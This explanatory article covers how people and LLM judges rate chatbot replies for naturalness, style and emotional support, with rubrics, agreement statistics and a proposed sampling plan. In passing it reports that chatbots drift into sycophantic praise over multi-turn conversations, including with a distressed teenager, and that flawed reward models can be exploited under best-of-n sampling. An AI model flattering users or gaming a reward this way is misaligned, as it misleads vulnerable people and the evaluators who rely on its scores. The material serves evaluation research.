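# Human evaluation of chatbot replies for naturalness, style and emotional support

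## What raters are asked to judge

In human evaluation of chatbot replies, people read what a conversational language model wrote and record how good they think it is. Conversational language models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, are programs that generate the next message in an exchange. Researchers and companies run these tests to compare models or to find out whether a change in training improved the replies. They use human raters for qualities that nobody can look up, such as whether a reply sounds natural, whether its style fits, and whether it would help someone who is upset.

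Raters judge replies in one of two ways. In aspect scoring, they give each reply a separate score for each quality. In pick-the-best, they read several replies to the same message and choose one. Each reply being judged is called a candidate reply, and the conversation up to the message that needs an answer is called the context. Many tests also include a reference answer, a reply, usually written by a person, that serves as a model or a point of comparison.

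In an invented example, the context is a single message: "I failed my driving test again. Everyone else passed first time. I feel stupid." The reference answer is "That sounds really hard, and it doesn't mean you're stupid," and there are five candidate replies.

| Reply | Text | Character |
|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are valid, and I'm always here for you." | Warm but generic |
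| B | "That sounds really hard, and it does mean you're stupid." | One word away from the reference answer, with the opposite meaning |
| C | "Ouch. Twice in a row stings. Do you want to vent or plan the next one?" | Casual and specific |
| D | "Before your next test: • Get the examiner's list of faults. • Book two lessons on those faults. • Take a mock test. • Sleep well the night before." | A bulleted list of advice |
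| E | "Failing a driving test is common. You can book another once the waiting period ends." | Fluent but cold |

### Why there is no answer key

The message in the example asks no question, so raters can't look up an answer and mark each reply right or wrong, as they could if the user had asked how long they must wait before booking another test. The reference answer offers reassurance and reply C offers a choice. They have no whole word in common, yet both are decent replies. Which is better depends on whether this user wants to hear that they aren't stupid or would rather complain for a while. Reply B would be bad for any user, but nobody can list all the good replies in advance.

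Madani and Srihari (2025), in *ESC-Judge*, object on these grounds to scores that measure how closely a reply resembles a single reference reply. Such scores, they write, "implicitly assume one 'correct' reply" and ignore the many valid ways to counsel someone. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) says this variety is why scores based on shared word sequences correlate poorly with human judgement. Users also differ in what they want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine two groups who write "I'm struggling with a loss", one hoping for a reply that affirms their faith and the other for a secular one. Their survey suggests that such splits are common. About 15,000 people in five countries chose among four replies to everyday requests, and within every country the choices ranged widely between traditional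 and secular values.

In casual talk, too, several replies can be equally good, though less is at stake. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) includes a chat from its EmpatheticDialogues dataset in which a speaker reports winning $100 on a scratch card and the listener asks how often they play the lottery. Asking what they will spend the money on would have worked just as well.

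That leaves a person's reaction as the thing to measure. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, write that success in emotional conversations is "less about factual correctness" than about responding to a person's state with nuance. The most direct measurement comes from the person in distress. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, had help-seekers rate the intensity of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after chatting with a trained supporter, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. (That drop probably flatters the supporters somewhat, since an improvement of at least one point was among the criteria for keeping a conversation.)

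Most tests have no access to the original user, so they show the transcript to other people and ask them to judge on the user's behalf. A language model can also do the judging. Such a model is called an LLM judge, and its reliability is assessed by how often it agrees with people. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark built on 300 emotional-support dialogues, reports 78.7% agreement between LLM judges and human raters, compared with 79.5% between human raters.

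### Naturalness, style and emotional support

An aspect is one quality that raters judge separately from the others.

Naturalness is whether the reply reads like something a person would write at that point in the conversation. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) instructs raters not to give a high score for grammar alone, and to mark down replies that read like a checklist or an encyclopedia entry. Reply D would score badly on naturalness, although every line is correct English.

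Style is the way a reply is written. *CommunityBench* (2026) includes slang, formality and emotional intensity in style, and asks raters whether they match the way a particular online community usually writes. Whether a style is good therefore depends on how well it fits the context. The "Ouch" in reply C suits a friend-like chatbot but would be odd coming from a driving-test agency. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) uses separate scores for style consistency, content and reasonableness.

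For emotional support, raters judge whether the reply would help the user feel less distressed and cope with the problem. Liu and colleagues divide support into exploring the problem, comforting the person and suggesting what to do, and they treat empathy as only one of its necessary parts. Advice given before any exploring can be irrelevant or even offensive, and comfort without any follow-up may leave the person no better off. Under this division, reply A only comforts and reply D only suggests. Reply C is short, but it acknowledges the hurt and asks what the user wants next.

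A reply can be natural or supportive without being both. Reply E could plausibly come from a busy acquaintance, but it gives no support. An invented reply such as "I recognise that this result has caused you distress. It is not an indication of low intelligence" has the right content but sounds like a formal letter.

Real chatbots can also write fluently without showing much empathy. Rashkin and colleagues asked raters to score replies from 1 to 5. A model trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations scored 3.89 for fluency and 2.31 for empathy, and further training on the researchers' own dataset raised these scores to 4.30 and 3.25. The fluency question asked only whether the language was understandable and accurate, which is a lower standard than naturalness. The results therefore show that clear replies can lack empathy, but they don't quite show that natural replies can.

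In *EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026), raters compared replies from a new system with replies from seven others. Leaving out ties and similar verdicts, the new system won 73.5% of comparisons on whether the speaker would feel responded to and 75.9% on how specific the reply was to the context. It won 57.7% on naturalness, which is too close to half to rule out no difference. In *HEART*, LLM judges gave the scores for each dimension. Polaris 4.0, a healthcare model from Hippocratic AI, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 for sounding like a thoughtful human (79.1 to 62.9) but lower for attunement to the details of the conversation (77.2 to 91.3).

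Asking raters to score several aspects of a reply doesn't guarantee that they judge each one separately. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts answer the questions from four frameworks for judging empathic communication, including EmpatheticDialogues. The variance inflation factor was above 10 for all three EmpatheticDialogues questions (empathy, relevance and fluency), which means that the scores on the other two questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each. This may be partly because people wrote the replies, and people perhaps seldom write replies that are fluent but cold.

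### A level or a winner

In aspect scoring, the rater reads one reply and scores each aspect using a rubric, which contains written questions, definitions and score levels. If a rater gives reply E a 4 for naturalness and a 1 for emotional support on a five-point scale, those scores describe E independently of other replies and identify emotional support as its weakness. But one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. Madani and Srihari prefer comparing replies, partly because they consider it easier than scoring on an absolute scale, though they do not test this.

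In pick-the-best, the rater sees all the replies to one context together and chooses the best. This is called best-of-five when there are five replies and pairwise comparison when there are two. Five is more than usual, as Zhang and colleagues put the usual maximum at four. Suppose ten raters see replies A to E, and six choose C, three choose A and one chooses E. Reply C has 60% of the picks, where random guessing would give it about 20%, so the result is clear and easy to explain. But B and D both get no picks, even if one is an insult and the other is only tone-deaf. The picks also don't show whether C was good or only the least bad. Jin and colleagues let their raters answer that neither reply would do, or that both were bad, and raters did so in 94 of 800 judgements.

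Which reply wins also depends on which replies the rater is shown. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models each produce sets of four replies by ordinary random sampling, and on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that expressed traditional values. In the other sets, a rater who wanted such a reply would have had to pick a different one, and the data would record that choice as the rater's preference.

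The wording of the question determines what raters' choices measure. *HEART* asked raters for the message that best continued the conversation "in a natural and empathic way", which combines two aspects in a single choice. Another option is to ask for a separate winner on each aspect, as Liu and colleagues did.

Much current practice comes from two older datasets that researchers still use. Jin and colleagues tested their system on EmpatheticDialogues, and *HEART* took its dialogues from ESConv. EmpatheticDialogues, from 2019, contains 24,850 short conversations by 810 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), each about a situation that goes with one of 32 emotions. The 1-to-5 questions on empathy, relevance and fluency came with this dataset. ESConv, published by Liu and colleagues in 2021, contains 1,053 longer support conversations. Of the 5,449 people who applied to play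 the supporter, 425 passed the training. To test chatbots, the team had each participant talk to two of them and say which was better on fluency, identifying the problem, comforting, suggestions and overall. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, considers ESConv insufficient to capture real-world counselling, but ESConv's questions are still in use. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) had three annotators rank systems on four of ESConv's five criteria. *UP-NRPA* (2026) asks which assistant is "more skilled at comforting you", almost the same wording as in 2021. The 2021 raters had chatted with the systems themselves, whereas the three annotators in *UP-NRPA*, who came from computer science and language processing, reviewed dialogue scenarios.

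### Best-of-five is not best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has a similar name to best-of-five, but it is a way of producing a reply. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as a procedure in which a program draws *n* replies from one model for the same prompt, scores each, and returns only the highest-scoring reply to the user. The scores come from a reward model, a second program meant to give better replies higher scores, rather than from raters. In best-of-five, people choose among replies that usually come from different systems, and their choices are used to evaluate those systems.

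A study can use both a program to select replies and human raters to compare them. The system of Jin and colleagues can draw four replies from one model and keep the one whose emotional orientation best matches a prediction. Human raters compared its output with that of a version that skipped this step, and the full system won 68.1% of the decided comparisons while using about four times as much computation. The human test was needed because a program can pick a bad reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of training methods that use human preferences, warns that when the reward model is flawed, drawing more replies can make the result worse, because it gives more chances of finding one that scores well by exploiting the flaw. A system that sends its best of sixteen attempts also has an advantage over one that sends its first, so anyone who runs a best-of-five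 comparison should find out whether some of the candidates had already been chosen by best-of-*n* selection.

### Reliability and validity

Scores are reliable if different examiners would give much the same ones, and valid if they measure the quality they are named after. If a driving test consisted only of parallel parking, its scores would be reliable, because two examiners in the same car would nearly always agree on whether the wheels touched the kerb. But the test would have poor validity, because it would reveal little about whether the learner is safe on a motorway. Asking "Does this person have good judgement on the road?" would address the right quality, but the two examiners might well disagree on the answer.

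Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed more about whether a supporter had given unsolicited advice, which is visible in the text, than about whether the supporter had demonstrated understanding, which has to be inferred. They measured agreement with a form of kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The median between pairs of experts was 0.69 for unsolicited advice. It was 0.43 for demonstrated understanding and 0.29 for a similar question from an older framework. A test that ranked chatbot replies by how much practical advice they contain would probably get high agreement, and reply D would come first.

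## Choosing the conversations and how much of each to judge

The driving-test message is an easy context. The user explains what happened and how they feel, and shows no sign that they would reject a kind reply. In an invented continuation, the chatbot sends something kind and the user answers, "You'd say that to anyone." Reply A would now make matters worse, because the user is complaining about generic warmth. A test made up of opening messages could rank the same five systems differently from one made up of awkward moments like this, even with the same raters and rubric.

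Whoever sets up a test therefore has to decide which contexts to use and whether raters should read one reply, a whole conversation, or a batch of replies from one system before giving a judgement.

### Why easy contexts make systems look alike

In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the user's behaviour matters. Eight experienced counsellors first chatted with Chinese support systems while playing the kind of client they find hard to help. From these chats and from interviews, the researchers listed difficult behaviours, such as giving minimal answers, rejecting every suggestion and holding back the central problem. They then prompted a language model to play a help-seeker who behaves this way. The prompt controls how engaged, resistant, terse and open the help-seeker is. A separate component chooses the help-seeker's emotion at each turn, with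 a 30% chance of forcing a change for the worse. The simulator doesn't deliberately produce signs of serious risk, so the results provide little evidence about crises.

The researchers picked 50 challenging client profiles and ran each one twice with 17 systems. In one run, the difficult help-seeker played the client. In the other, an ordinary simulated help-seeker played the client, given only the profile. An LLM judge scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Since both runs used the same 50 problems, the difference in scores comes from how the client behaves.

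| System | Empathy, ordinary help-seekers | Empathy, difficult help-seekers | Engagement, ordinary help-seekers | Engagement, difficult help-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 | 3.12 | 4.94 | 1.82 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 5.00 | 2.82 | 4.94 | 1.68 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 5.00 | 2.76 | 5.00 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 4.90 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 4.28 | 2.06 | 3.60 | 1.20 |

With ordinary help-seekers, four of these systems got the top mark of 5 for empathy in every one of their 50 conversations. This is a ceiling effect, where scores bunch at the top of the scale and nobody can tell good systems apart. With difficult help-seekers, the same four differed by up to 0.84 points.

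Easy contexts cause this because they have so many good replies that any competent system will find one. A rater can't give more than 5, so a system that only just deserves the 5 gets the same score as one that could have handled a far more awkward user. Hiring more raters doesn't help, as they will only confirm the fives. (Bunched scores also tend to lower kappa, even when raters seldom disagree.)

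Adding a few hard contexts helps little if their scores are averaged with those from easy ones. Suppose systems X and Y both average 5 on 45 easy contexts, but on five hard ones X averages 4 and Y averages 2. Their overall averages are 4.9 and 4.7, so the two-point gap on the hard contexts shrinks to 0.2.

Contexts can also be too hard to reveal differences between systems. On mood improvement, Yang and colleagues' judge gave two specialised Chinese models, SimPsybot and MindChat, 3.20 and 1.30 with ordinary help-seekers, but with difficult ones both got 1.00, the lowest possible score. A small pilot can catch either problem. One simple measure, used in *EmoHarbor* (2026), another benchmark for emotional support, is the share of system pairs whose ratings differ significantly. Five systems make ten pairs, so if only two pairs differ, the share is 0.2. A share that low might mean that the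 contexts are too easy or too hard, but it could also mean that there are too few ratings or that the systems really are about equally good.

### How far to trust the drop

Some of the fall in Yang and colleagues' scores comes from the design of their test. Their engagement scale depends partly on whether the user wants to keep talking, and they had told the simulated user to be reluctant. The fall in empathy is better evidence because the empathy scale describes the supporter's replies. But the judge's empathy scores matched the counsellors' poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.28 across eight systems, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The scores also depend heavily on which model plays the help-seeker. SoulChat2.0, a support system, scored 1.68 for empathy when a small Qwen model played the difficult client and 2.62 when GPT-4o did.

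An LLM judge might also mark a supporter down just because the client is unpleasant. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) tested this by comparing diverse, resistant simulated help-seekers with the more cooperative ones from *ESC-Judge*. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 dialogues. With the harder help-seekers, the students' scores for identifying the problem were 1.17 points lower, and the automatic judge's were 0.73 lower. For comforting, the students' scores were 0.90 lower and the judge's 0.83 lower. So trained people saw the drop too, but there were only two of them, and an unhappy client may also sway human raters.

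The transcripts give a more concrete reason to include difficult users. In two of Yang and colleagues' simulated conversations, a man is caught between his mother and his wife, who disagree about looking after the baby. He dismisses the first attempts at help and asks what he should actually do. GPT-5.4 replies that its question was not much use and gives him sentences to say to each woman. GPT-4o keeps telling him to listen to both sides, and suggests a family counsellor when he objects again. This difference would not have appeared if he had simply thanked the models.

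A study with room for only one kind of difficult user should probably choose one whose mood worsens during the conversation. When Yang and colleagues tested SoulChat2.0 with simulated users who showed one difficult behaviour at a time, emotional volatility cut its empathy score from 4.44 to 2.16, while holding back personal details cut it only to 4.14. These results come from one system and one simulator, so a pilot with the systems under test would be a better guide. *HEART*'s adversarial dialogues are another source of hard contexts.

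### One reply or the whole conversation

The cheapest unit to judge is a single reply to a fixed context. Every system answers the same message, and raters can get through many replies in an hour and trace a bad score to particular words. They can see that reply D is a list and reply E is cold, but not whether the system would adjust after a complaint or had said the same thing three messages earlier.

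When raters judge a whole conversation, they can notice contradictions, repetition and a user who gradually gives up. But a score of 3 for twenty messages doesn't show which message went wrong.

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two units using chatbots that are now very old. Some crowdworkers chatted and chose between two possible replies at each turn, while others read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. One pair of models differed only in that one had extra training on dialogue. The chatters preferred that model's replies 80% of the time, and the readers preferred that model 70% of the time. When asked which model sounded more human, the chatters chose it 81% of the time and the readers 54%. Smith and colleagues suggest that people easily notice a nonsensical reply to a message they have just written,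 but are more likely to miss one when skimming someone else's chat.

When two models differed only in size, raters were almost evenly split (48%) when comparing single replies, but chose the larger model 56% of the time when comparing whole conversations. Comparing whole conversations may reveal small differences that no single reply shows, but three pairs of models are too few to establish that this holds generally.

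The score for a whole conversation can also differ from the average score of its replies. In Smith and colleagues' data, people's final ratings followed their ratings of the later replies more closely than those of the earlier ones, perhaps because they remembered the end best. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) reports that average turn ratings matched the overall ratings of outside readers reasonably well, but not those of the people who had held the conversation. The readers could reread the conversation, whereas the participants had to remember it.

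Showing raters the whole conversation but having them score only the last reply is a sensible compromise for most tests. Scoring every reply in a long conversation can produce unreliable labels, even when the raters are experts. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. When clinicians labelled the conversations turn by turn, they didn't agree well enough for the labels to be usable. They agreed much more about the final reply, with a kappa of 0.64, so the benchmark scores only that reply and shows the rest of the conversation as context.

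### Repetition that a single reply cannot show

Some faults become visible only across many replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support with relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. Three models each answered every post, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies in total. 500 online raters scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5. Each rater saw four to eight replies, one at a time, below the posts they answered, and wasn't told who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged 4.14, 4.18 and 4.20.

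The researchers also labelled each part of a reply with one of ten supportive tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the problem, asking a question or giving advice. Paraphrasing appeared in at least 97% of each model's replies and advice in at least 89%. The models also usually used the tactics in the same order. They opened by paraphrasing and validating, perhaps with an "I'm so sorry to hear that", and then moved between advice or information and further reassurance. This template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the human ones.

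The researchers had fitted the template to these same replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 new posts and newer versions of the models. It matched 60% to 83% of the new model replies but only 6% of the human ones. These human replies were popular Reddit comments, many of which told a personal story, so the 6% isn't really comparable with the earlier human figure.

The raters had almost no chance of noticing any of this, because the sameness appears only across replies. A single model reply is about as varied as a human one, with the models using between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics per reply and the human writers using 5.5. Even a rater who knew the template would learn little from one reply. If 85% of a model's replies and 40% of human replies fit the template, a reply that fits is only about twice as likely to come from the model as from a person. A rater would learn much more from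 ten replies in a row by the same writer. If each reply is independent of the others, all ten will fit about 20% of the time for the model and about 0.01% of the time for people.

The same is true of reply A. A rater who sees "Your feelings are valid, and I'm always here for you" once may well find it kind. A rater who saw it given in reply to twenty different messages probably wouldn't, but twenty raters who each saw it once would all score it well.

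Whether the repetition does any harm depends on how people use the chatbot. Someone who writes to it once won't notice, but someone who returns every week might, and there is some evidence that it matters to them. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied people's support conversations with older models, including GPT-4. They calculated how often a tactic used in one reply came back in the next, which they call stickiness. If 100 replies contain advice and 50 of the next replies do too, the stickiness of advice is 0.50. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, while human supporters scored 0.27. Users were somewhat less willing to talk to the chatbot again when stickiness was higher, but the correlation (−0.29) doesn't establish that the repetition put them off.

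### What changes in later turns

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, tracked reply quality through one long conversation, a training exercise in which a customer negotiates a software contract with a supplier. A scriptwriter had already written the supplier's lines. A small language model (Llama 3 8B, further trained on similar exercises) wrote an alternative for each of 23 turns. The researchers split the turns into two sessions to avoid tiring the 38 raters, who each did one. At every turn the raters chose between the scripted line and the model's, and afterwards they scored both on six aspects.

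On overall quality, scored from 1 to 5, the model fell a further 0.029 points behind the script with each turn. The fitted trend puts the two almost level at turn 1 and about 0.66 points apart at turn 23. On naturalness, scored from 1 to 3, the model began about 0.08 points ahead, which could easily be chance, and finished about 0.38 behind. A test that used only the opening turns would have shown no clear difference between them.

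In Lu and colleagues' data, the script improved by 0.027 points per turn while the model stayed roughly level, although they describe this as a decline in the model's quality. The direct choices support the trend less well. Most raters preferred the scripted line in 20 of the 23 turns, but the share choosing the model's line varied widely, from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, with no significant trend. All 23 turns also come from one negotiation, so a few well-written lines near the end of the script could account for part of the slope.

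A single-turn test can miss a mistake like one the model made in a price negotiation. By turn 20, the customer and supplier are haggling over how much the price will rise. The customer offers a two-year contract "for 12%", and the model, playing the supplier, replies that it could probably manage a 14% discount. Someone who saw only those two messages might find the answer generous, because only the earlier turns show that the 14% should be an increase.

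Faults of manner can also develop over a conversation. *FIGS* (2026) tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in conversations with five user messages. Only 6% of the sycophantic failures its LLM judge identified were in the first reply, compared with 34% to 38% of failures of coldness or lecturing. A single-turn test is therefore a very poor way to look for flattery, though a fair way to look for coldness.

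*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) gives an example of flattery building up over a conversation in which a 16-year-old tells a chatbot about a pregnancy. When the model received the whole post at once, it balanced practical guidance with reassurance. When it received the same story over several turns, it began with planning and gradually shifted to mostly praise.

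Scores from short and long conversations are hard to compare when the conversations also differ in other ways. In *DistressBench*, models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-turn conversations and 68.5% in longer ones. But these were different conversations, and the longer ones may simply have been harder. Rein and colleagues don't explain the gap.

The conversation history can also be a problem, because the model may not have shaped it. In Lu and colleagues' exercise, the customer's next line always followed the script, whatever the model had just said as the supplier. Rein and colleagues had each model write all of its own replies while the user's messages stayed fixed, after checking that those messages still made sense. In a live chat, the user can respond to what the system says, but then every system faces a different conversation.

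### A sampling plan

A workable plan starts with 40 conversations, 20 ordinary and 20 hard. The ordinary ones should come from the chatbot's intended users, or people as similar to them as possible, and cover the range of subjects they bring up. In the hard ones, the user rejects advice, says very little or becomes more upset. Counsellors can write these, or a simulator can draft them and a person can remove the implausible ones.

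Each conversation then supplies three contexts, ending at the user's first, fourth and tenth messages. That makes 120 contexts, with 20 for each combination of difficulty and depth. Cutting the same conversation at three points keeps the subject and the user constant, which makes later turns easier to compare with earlier ones than in *DistressBench*. The three contexts from one conversation aren't independent, though, so margins of error should be based on a sample of 40 conversations, not 120 contexts. If the chats open with "Hi, how are you?", the first cut should come after the greetings, because Smith and colleagues found that their raters could barely tell most models apart during greetings.

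Raters see the whole history but judge only the last reply. They should judge all the systems over the same days, since Smith and colleagues found that a single system's scores varied a lot with the day they were collected. The results need a separate line for ordinary and hard contexts at each depth, because an overall average would shrink any gap that appears only in hard contexts late in a conversation.

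The 120 contexts still can't show how a system behaves after its own earlier replies, so the plan also needs perhaps ten live conversations per system, each judged as a whole. For the same reason, Zhan and colleagues excluded replies to ready-made histories when they counted repeated tactics.

Repetition needs a separate check. The simplest is to put 20 of one system's replies to different opening messages on a single page and ask a few raters what the replies have in common. The raters should do the same with 20 human replies to the same messages, without knowing which page is which, because people also have habits. To measure repetition, someone can label the tactics in the live conversations and calculate stickiness, which is how often a tactic used in one reply appears again in the next. A system that gave advice at random in 80% of its replies would have a stickiness of 0.80 for advice,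 so stickiness is only informative when compared with how often advice follows a reply that contained none.

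## Writing the scoring rubric

Suppose three raters score reply D, the bulleted list, for naturalness from 1 to 5 with no further instructions. One gives it 5 because every line is correct English. Another gives it 1 because people don't answer an upset friend in bullet points, and the third gives it 2 because it sounds like a chatbot. The average is 2.7, but it means very little because the raters were judging three different things. The rubric has to define naturalness as one of the three.

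### What counts as natural

Naturalness in its loosest sense means fluency, as in the EmpatheticDialogues question. Current chatbots are rarely hard to understand, so nearly every reply would get a 5.

*VIBE-Bench* treats naturalness as conversational form and penalizes checklists. A level 3 reply is fluent but somewhat formulaic, while a level 5 reply flows like a thoughtful reply from a person.

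*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that listen to speech, rates naturalness as human-likeness on a four-level scale. A reply gets 1 if it only comments on the conversation, for example by remarking that the speaker seems upset, and 2 if it mixes such comments with a direct answer. It gets 3 if it answers directly but in a formulaic, AI-like way, and 4 if it closely resembles fluent human conversation. The bottom two levels were useful for older audio models, which tended to analyse what they heard. But the five models that can speak received average scores between 3.77 and 3.95 from an LLM judge, so for them this was almost a two-level scale.

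A reply can be conversational in form without being human-like. For example, the invented reply "That sounds horrible. I'm here day or night, and I never get tired of listening" reads smoothly as conversation, but no person could truthfully write it.

People also look for different signs of human-likeness. In *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026), 69 people played a doctor, chatted with pairs of chatbots playing the patient, and chose which one in each pair seemed more human. Afterwards, 55 of them described how they had decided.

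| Criterion | Respondents (of 55) |
|---|---|
| Naturalness of the conversation | 24 |
| Brevity | 22 |
| Recognisable marks of AI, such as long dashes | 18 |
| Excessive politeness or formality | 17 |
| Gut feeling | 14 |
| Casual language | 12 |
| Imperfections, filler words and punctuation | 11 |

Fewer than half mentioned even the most common criterion, naturalness, which only restates the question. A rater who looks for brevity and one who looks for casual language could easily rank the same two replies differently.

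Human-likeness may also be the wrong goal. Hasan and colleagues drew up 16 statements that help distinguish people from AI in transcripts of Turing tests, where a judge chats with a person and a program and guesses which is which. Their scoring formula counts small typos, impatience and ending the chat quickly as signs of a human. A support chatbot could therefore raise its score by being curt with someone who is upset. For most chatbots, it is more useful to define naturalness as conversational form. Human-likeness makes more sense for a program that plays a patient so that trainee doctors can practise.

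### Style needs a target

Raters need to know the target style before they can score a reply's style. The target can be a persona (a friend who texts in short bursts), a register the user requested ("explain it plainly, no jokes") or a reference answer whose style the reply should match. The target should appear next to every reply, because without it raters will probably score how much they like the style.

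A scoring standard that suits one setting may not suit another. Hasan and colleagues combined their 16 statements into a single score, where a result above zero indicates a human, and applied it to conversations about cancer care. The human conversations averaged −1.66, which is in the AI range, probably because brief and casual replies raise the score considerably and are less common in consultations. The AI conversations averaged −4.68, so the score still separated the two groups, but zero no longer worked as the cut-off.

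Style questions are easiest to answer when they concern features anyone can see. Some of the 16 statements do, such as those on whether the writer uses lowercase or abbreviations. A program can count words, emojis and bullet points, so raters can focus on whether the whole reply fits the target style. Keeping kindness out of the target style also helps, because if the persona is "warm and caring", a cold reply will lose marks for both style and support.

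### Four kinds of emotional support

Emotional support can mean warmth, an accurate understanding of the user's situation, exploration (inviting the user to say more) or useful help. Of the five driving-test replies, only C has a little of each.

Researchers disagree on whether advice should raise or lower the score. In Perceived Empathy, one of the four frameworks Kumar and colleagues studied, practical advice is a form of support. In another, Lend an Ear, unsolicited advice is a fault. Reply D would score well on the first and badly on the second. If a rubric contains only the words "emotional support", each rater has to decide whether D's list counts as support or as a fault.

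*ComPASS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chatbots that can use tools such as a music recommender, describes five levels of empathy. The table condenses them and adds a possible score for each driving-test reply.

| Score | Description | Driving-test reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finds the core of the emotion, matches its intensity and adds an insight or encouragement beyond what the user expected | None |
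| 4 | Warm, natural and closely fitted to this user's situation | C |
| 3 | Recognises the right emotion but answers with a polite, one-size-fits-all template | A |
| 2 | Stiff and mechanical, or lectures when the user needs comfort | D |
| 1 | Perfunctory, cold or wrong about the emotion | B, E |

The middle of this scale is easy to use because a rater can choose between 3 and 4 by checking whether the reply contains anything specific to this user, which is the main difference between A and C. The top level is harder because the rater has to decide what the core of the emotion is and whether the reply exceeds expectations. A single empathy score also can't show whether a reply lost marks for coldness or for misunderstanding the problem. Separate questions would, provided raters can agree on the answers.

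### Which questions raters agree on

Kumar and colleagues tested agreement on 21 questions from four frameworks. They took 50 conversations from each framework's dataset, 200 in all. In each conversation, someone describes a personal problem and a human supporter responds.

| Framework | Questions | Scale | What raters judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 3 | 5-point | Empathy, relevance and fluency |
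| EPITOME | 3 | 3-point | Warmth, exploration and communicated understanding |
| Perceived Empathy | 9 | 7-point | Whether the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, cared for and so on, plus emotional support, practical advice and effort |
| Lend an Ear | 6 | 5-point | Validating, encouraging the person to say more, showing understanding, unsolicited advice, turning to oneself and dismissing emotions |

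Three communication experts who co-wrote the study each gave 1,050 scores, as did each of three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Crowdworkers gave another 2,844 scores, which came with the original datasets for three of the four frameworks.

The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The table gives the results for ten of the questions. The first column of figures shows the median kappa of the three expert pairs. The other two compare the crowd and Gemini with the median of the three experts' scores.

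| What raters judged | Expert and expert | Crowd and experts | Gemini and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Trying to explore the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
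| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Communicating an understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The experts agreed most about visible acts, such as asking questions or giving advice, and much less about whether a reply communicated understanding. But agreement on paraphrasing, which is fairly visible, was only 0.43, perhaps because raters also had to judge whether the paraphrase showed understanding. Agreement reached 0.60 on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, even though judging this takes a good deal of inference. Agreement on fluency may have been low because most of the replies were easy to read, and kappa is lower when scores are bunched together.

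Raters can underline the words that justify each score. In an EPITOME conversation about loneliness, the experts underlined "Being alone is difficult" as a weak sign of understanding. The crowdworker underlined "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the supporter, and gave the top score. Without the underlining, the gap between their scores would have looked like an ordinary difference of opinion.

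### Crowdworkers, experts and the person with the problem

The median agreement between the crowd and the experts was only 0.33. The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In EPITOME, crowdworkers found strong communication of understanding in 50% of conversations, while the experts found it in 20%. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in that way.

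A little training doesn't seem to close the gap between crowdworkers and experts. The EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice judgements. They still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other about whether a reply explored the person's feelings.

This doesn't prove that the experts were right. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. The crowd's median agreement with them was 0.33, while the experts' was 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the people who had shared their problems both inflated their scores out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Even if they're right, someone who wants to know whether users will like a reply can't assume that expert scores will predict this.

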